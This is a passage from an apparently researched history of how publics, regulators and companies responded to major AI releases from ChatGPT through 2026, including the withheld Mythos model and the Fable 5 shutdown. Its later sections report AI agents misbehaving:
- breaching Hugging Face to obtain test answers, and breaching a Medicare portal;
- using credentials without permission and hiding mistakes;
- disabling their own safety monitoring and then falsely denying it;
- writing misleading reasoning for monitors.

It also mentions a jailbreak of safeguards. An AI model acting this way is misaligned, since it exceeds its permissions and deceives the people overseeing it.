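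Pew Research Center's surveys show more clearly how opinion changed. In November 2021, 37% of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 38%. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it was still about half in 2024 and 2025. The release therefore had almost no immediate effect on opinion. Worry, though not backlash, grew over the following months, while people tried chatbots, read about the pause letter and heard politicians discuss the risks. The surveys cannot separate these influences.

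### Users who would have something to lose

By the spring of 2023, a government that banned ChatGPT would be taking it away from people who had begun to rely on it. Within days of Italy's privacy order against ChatGPT, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini publicly called the order disproportionate. New York City's schools blocked the chatbot in January 2023 for fear of cheating but lifted the restriction in May, when the chancellor said they had overlooked its potential. By contrast, nobody had come to rely on embryo editing when China punished He Jiankui.

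In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported an experiment in which using ChatGPT made professionals both more excited and more worried about automation. The participants completed writing tasks, and those given ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and produced better work.

The organised critics were mostly people whose work the models had learned from or might replace. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Authors and newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright. These groups had unions, lawyers and specific demands. Ordinary users were numerous but unorganised, and they were still a minority even in the United States, where only 18% of adults told Pew in mid-2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT. Users mattered mainly because officials could foresee their complaints about a ban, which may be one reason regulators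 preferred to set conditions on the product.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia

By January 2025 specialists had good reason to expect a model like R1. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that a model could solve harder problems by working through a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model in November. In late December it published V3, the model it built R1 on. The V3 technical report included the cost of the final training run, but investors paid little attention to the figure for a month.

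R1 appeared on 20 January with a research paper and a licence that let anyone use or modify it. By 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. That day, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers used, fell by 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that if a Chinese company with limited access to chips could build such a model cheaply, others would need fewer chips too. But cheaper AI can also increase the demand for computing, and the fear did not last. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

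The cost that caused the alarm was $5.6 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covered only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in its report that it left out earlier research and failed experiments, and it also did not include the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. These figures measure different things, so they can all be roughly right, but newspapers often compared the smallest with American companies' total budgets.

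OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its models. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of the work. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in AI prices. He was a competitor and wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, but prices had in fact been falling rapidly.

### Restrictions on the app

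Governments moved faster against DeepSeek than they had against ChatGPT. The Italian regulator asked the company on 28 January how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied, much as Clearview had, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices within about two weeks of the market fall. South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February and allowed them again in late April, after the company changed its privacy practices.

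The main concern behind the restrictions was that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China, where the state could demand it. The restrictions did little to limit access to the model itself. Microsoft was offering R1 from its own servers by the end of January, and nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

In China, DeepSeek's service was subject to the rules the country had written after ChatGPT's release. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek's among the services that had completed the filing process.

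### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The day before the market fell, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits the reaction fairly well, though not quite as he meant it. In both cases, the public warnings had gone largely unnoticed, and commentators read too much into one striking number, the weight of the satellite or the cost of a training run for R1.

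The Sputnik comparison fits the events less well. Outsiders could not inspect Soviet rockets, but they could run R1 on their own computers and check its abilities within days. The United States created a space agency and passed an education law after Sputnik, whereas it made its main AI decisions of January 2025 before Nvidia's share price fell. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, appeared with OpenAI and its partners the next day to announce a $500 billion plan for data centres, and on 23 January ordered a new policy to secure American dominance in AI. On 27 January he called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", giving a new reason for a course he had already chosen.

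R1's effect on export controls was also mixed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips Nvidia designed to comply with American limits. Some people concluded that the limits had failed, and others that they needed to be stricter. In April 2025 the administration restricted another chip Nvidia made for China, but in July it said it would allow sales again.

### Safety rules at home, competition abroad

After ChatGPT, senators asked an American company how to make its products safe, but after R1 they talked about losing to China. Senator Josh Hawley took part in both discussions. In 2023 he was the senior Republican at Blumenthal's hearing, and the two later proposed licences for advanced AI. Two days after Nvidia's share price fell, he introduced a bill to cut the United States off from Chinese AI technology. He also continued to work on safety, and in September 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed compulsory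 testing of advanced models.

Other countries do not fit the pattern. Italy's regulator applied the same privacy law to both companies, each foreign to Italy, but the results differed because OpenAI cooperated and DeepSeek did not. In China, an American company's surprise release led to both a commercial race and strict rules for Chinese companies. France and Germany resisted strict duties on general-purpose models in 2023 because they wanted their own promising AI companies to compete.

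ChatGPT also set off a race in the United States. Google, which had kept its own chatbot out of general release, announced a rival product in February 2023, and Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine the same week. The US government had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the release of either ChatGPT or R1. R1's Chinese origin probably affected how American politicians talked about it, but the country also had a new president, who had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

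## Claude Mythos Preview, announced but withheld, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it was not going to release to the public. The earlier surprises from OpenAI and DeepSeek had been available to everyone. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Most people therefore learned what the model could do without being able to try it.

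The restricted release of Mythos had a minor precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Governments took little notice of GPT-2, whereas central bankers were meeting about Mythos within days of its announcement in 2026.

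### A leak before the announcement

Anthropic had planned a managed disclosure, but news of the model got out first. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft described the model as finished and far ahead of any other at hacking, and it set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

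Anthropic's publicity plan survived a leak, whereas He Jiankui's collapsed after a reporter found his trial in a public registry. The leaked document was publicity material Anthropic had prepared, so even the first reports relied on the company's own account of the danger and its remedy.

The official announcement came twelve days later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company expected these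 abilities to spread soon to other developers, including some who might not be committed to using them safely.

### Who knew before the public

Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. What the US government knew is less clear. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions only "ongoing discussions" with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and the evidence that it briefed them beforehand comes mainly from anonymous sources. A company official quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government before the limited release. They included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce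 Department. An unnamed source in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026) gave a similar account.

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and questioned them about the security of AI models. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) attributes this to CNBC. The call does not prove that Anthropic had told them about the model in advance, since the leak was already public. But the Treasury held an emergency meeting about the model on the day of the announcement, which it could hardly have done without some warning.

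Government agencies briefed on Mythos did not necessarily get access to it. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although other government agencies reportedly could. The Treasury, which had warned the banks about Mythos, was also trying to get access in mid-April.

### The bank meeting and the two weeks after it

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large American banks on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* and a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), all give this date, though some accounts are vague about it because the news came out over the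 following days. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, many of them already in Washington for another meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come, but his bank was a Glasswing partner.

Officials urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The advice was awkward because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, and the two were fighting in court. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system rather than the dispute.

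On 10 April Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had described the decision as its own, and nothing in its announcement supports Hassett's account. If he was right, the company was already waiting for the government's approval in April.

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks the same day. In Britain, the Bank of England and other authorities arranged to brief the heads of the largest banks, insurers and exchanges, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, mentioned Mythos in a speech on 15 April and said that cyber risk had risen faster than any other risk in regulators' rankings.

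Finance ministers and central bankers were by then in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that the model dominated their discussions. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) puts the war in the Middle East first and treats Mythos as an added source of dread. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said that no governance framework existed for such a model. Bailey asked when regulators should write one, a question known as Collingridge's dilemma. He said that if they acted too early they might miss the target or distort the technology, and if they acted too late it could get out of control.

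The financial authorities could act quickly because they had supervised banks' defences against hackers for years and already had committees for the purpose. They held briefings but did not write new rules.

### The demand for access

Outside the United States, most officials could not test the model they were being warned about. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, *Politico* asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic, and even it did not have access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did have access. An executive at a large European bank said the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's description was true, but that it was too early to know.

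Some of those without access to the model began to ask for it. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have it, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Indian payment companies also asked for access (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic planned to extend access to British financial institutions in late April. The European Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June, eight weeks after the model's announcement.

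These officials and companies objected to being left out, unlike critics of most other technologies disclosed after the fact. Hardly any of them told Anthropic that it should not have built Mythos. They had good reason to object, because a bank without access to the model could not easily find out what an attacker with a similar one might do to it. The restricted release first protected the organisations that Anthropic, a private company, had chosen. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem, since it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. In October 2026 it instead folded Glasswing into a larger programme of its own, with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply.

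### What the tests found

At first, almost everything known about Mythos came from Anthropic, whereas people could inspect DeepSeek's R1 within days of its release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the company's results on the day of the announcement. It described few of the software flaws Mythos had found in detail, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. It also included cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints, of some findings so that Anthropic could later release the documents and prove it already had them in April. Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

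The best early evidence from outside the company is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute tested the model on hacking puzzles and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and measured how far models stood above the trend since early 2025 (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

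| Source | Measure | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 181 | 2 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model |
| AI Security Institute | Success on expert-level puzzles | 73% | No model solved any before April 2025 |
| AI Security Institute | Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 22 of 32 | 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
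| Epoch AI | Months ahead of the trend | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. In May the institute tested a newer version, which Anthropic had given to its partners. That version completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and also solved the second simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

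People disagreed about whether Mythos was special partly because there were two versions of it. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released publicly, did about as well on many tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that several of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos, or tests too easy to show a difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The evidence that Mythos was better than earlier models at finding flaws is much weaker than the evidence that it was better at exploiting them. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the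 flaws Anthropic had chosen as examples. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised a few false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the tools the maintainers already had.

Users' experience was also mixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, told Axios that about 30% of the flaws reported by Mythos and two other models were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). It also said the models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

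### The charge of marketing

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, was also sceptical. Anthropic stood to gain. The announcement made banks on several continents want a product most of them could not buy, and the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing around the beginning of June.

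Anthropic has defended the restricted release by pointing to the danger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as a main reason for the careful release. In April, however, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that Mythos was not a "special model", that other companies would have similar ones within months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would catch up in a year to a year and a half (Fortune, 2026). Clark would probably not have said this if Anthropic had only wanted publicity.

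Tests supported Anthropic's warning that the model could exploit flaws, though they can't reveal the company's motives. Schneier himself accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack. The publicity helped Anthropic, but the danger was real, much as Groves's press releases served the Manhattan Project while describing a bomb that worked.

Clark was right that the lead would be short. On 16 April OpenAI said it was giving vetted organisations GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity. By late June Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that downloadable models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. If so, Glasswing gave defenders a head start of a few months.

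### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, whereas Biden's AI order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

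The order concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Officials are to develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Officials again had only the developer's own solution to copy, and the arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first.

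According to the administration, the framework was not regulation. Participation is voluntary, and one clause says the section cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) nevertheless compares the framework to Biden's revoked order, which had made reporting compulsory.

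### Released on Tuesday, withdrawn on Friday

On 9 June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public for the first time. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) describes two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tried for thousands of hours in total to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

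At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The letter gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found it. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that if the government applied this standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model. In an open letter, more than a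 hundred security specialists made a similar point about the model's abilities.

Only unnamed officials have given the government's side. One called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Another said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames bad personal relations and a government that was struggling to keep up with the technology and so hastily used a crude measure. Officials have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted or Anthropic played down the problem.

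The legal basis is also uncertain because the order is secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but no previous letter had covered every foreigner.

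An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a chatbot user receives the model's answers, not the model. The Commerce Department itself holds that technology is not released just because someone might later be able to get answers that do not exist yet. A category for the models themselves would have been simpler to apply, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule that contained it.

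Foreign governments discovered how much they depended on a decision in Washington. Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that the cut-off confirmed fears in Europe that the United States had a "kill switch" for its AI systems. The European Commission's access agreement was less than two weeks old. As worded, the directive also covered allied agencies, including the British institute that had just helped test Fable's safeguards and, if it had access, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, observed that the American approach now resembled China's, in which the state asserts control over the technology.

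Some access returned on 26 June and the rest on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive.

### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had a new series of models, GPT-5.6, ready that month. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release them only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but called it the best way to reach a wider release.

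Many observers, including groups on the left and the right, concluded that the United States now effectively licensed frontier models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the directive, argued that developers needed the government's permission to release one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, took the same view of the June order and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

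The administration's description is formally correct. No statute requires a licence, the order disclaims one, and the directive applied to two products of one company. Two episodes in one month are also a small sample. But the limited release of GPT-5.6 is strong evidence for the critics, because OpenAI restricted it without any published order, two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models. A company that has seen such a shutdown may find it hard to treat an official request as voluntary.

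An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because it would have published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI now faced something like the licence requirement that Sam Altman had proposed in 2023, but there was no licensing agency or licensing law. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not see what developers had to do to meet it.

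## Stronger unreleased models come to light, June to December 2026

Most of what outsiders learned about stronger unreleased models in the second half of 2026 came from security breaches, mathematical results and employees who talked to a reporter. Google announced its model in an orderly way in September, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs) had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

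OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series OpenAI had begun releasing in June. Another was more capable and had no public name. On 28 July OpenAI said this model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated. The public learned of the model's existence and its shutdown within a week.

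Hugging Face had published first, so OpenAI's disclosure was forced. OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed the activity, so it might have come forward anyway. OpenAI gave little detail at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing the company for more, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had replied that it was still investigating. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' later accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI then brought in two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

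Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. But he also said, in a comment OpenAI printed in its own statement, that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

### The Medicare portal

A less serious breach took much longer to become public. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request.

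OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

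Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay, and that three other government systems might have been affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

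The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the incident and another 29 to tell the agency, and the government then took 14 to tell the public. Albanese's complaint was fair, but the first delay may be the most worrying, because OpenAI apparently did not know what its own agent had done. A law that requires companies to report incidents cannot shorten that delay unless it also requires them to look for incidents.

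### OpenAI begins to publish its incidents

Outside researchers forced a third disclosure. On 4 September a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

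OpenAI published the rules in mid-September, along with six more incidents from the past year. Models had concealed mistakes, used credentials without permission, uploaded material to the public internet and communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. At least one of these models was unreleased. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its earlier disclosures too ad hoc and said it would publish incidents sooner, even before fully investigating them.

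By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company's suggestion that this could be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

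Regular reports are better than waiting for a victim or a researcher to speak up. They also give OpenAI more control over disclosure, since it decides what counts as an incident and how to describe it. A reader cannot tell from the total whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' or OpenAI looks harder for misbehavior.

### Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, and said it would withhold the model from the public for now to prevent hackers from misusing it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use the model and that Google had volunteered early access to the US government. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach."

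Google meant the restriction to be temporary and planned to extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it was satisfied with the safeguards, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Less than six months after Mythos, Google was using much the same approach as Anthropic, and OpenAI had used versions of it too.

### A proof as a disclosure

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, disclosed that a stronger, unreleased research version of Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It states that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function (inputs for which the function equals zero) all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of these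 zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a broader version of the problem, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the Lean version runs to millions of lines. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

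Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, called it the biggest thing that had ever happened in mathematics. "I really did not see this coming at all," he said. Yet Conrey was one of two outside experts who had examined Claude's August result for Anthropic. If he was surprised three months later, most other people had little chance of predicting this result from the August one.

The proof gave outsiders better evidence than they had about most unreleased models. In April, nearly everything they knew about Mythos came from Anthropic and a few testers, but anybody with enough computing power can check a proof in Lean without access to the model that found it. However, the proof shows only that the model is very good at mathematics, not whether it can hack a bank or whether Anthropic can control it.

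Anthropic had gone public the day before. Alpöge said he had consulted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, before announcing the proof, and acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. The publicity helped the company, though investors who bought shares on the first day did not know about the proof.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen sources and also identified the Claude model behind the Riemann proof as unreleased. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers would find technical solutions, and others wanted the companies to stop training new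 models.

According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared they would put profits first.

The sources were anonymous and the report contains no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how much stronger the internal models are than the public ones. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the report fits what the companies had already disclosed, and neither company denied it in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and had delayed training a recent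 model to improve security.

One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer the public only products built with them. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both involved systems that OpenAI was using internally. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but it does not protect outsiders from the model itself, and they may first hear of it when something goes wrong.

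### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The breach may have encouraged some people to sign, but the timing alone does not show that it prompted the letter.

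In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with the support of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. By contrast, most signers of the 2023 letter calling for a pause did not run AI laboratories.

In November, Amodei set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would apply to a company's own use of a model before release, which a rule about releases would not cover. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

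David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had also been sceptical about Mythos, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. Critics had said the same about the licences Altman proposed in 2023.

On 16 October, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about this bill, that it was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise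 enough" and said it would rewrite it.

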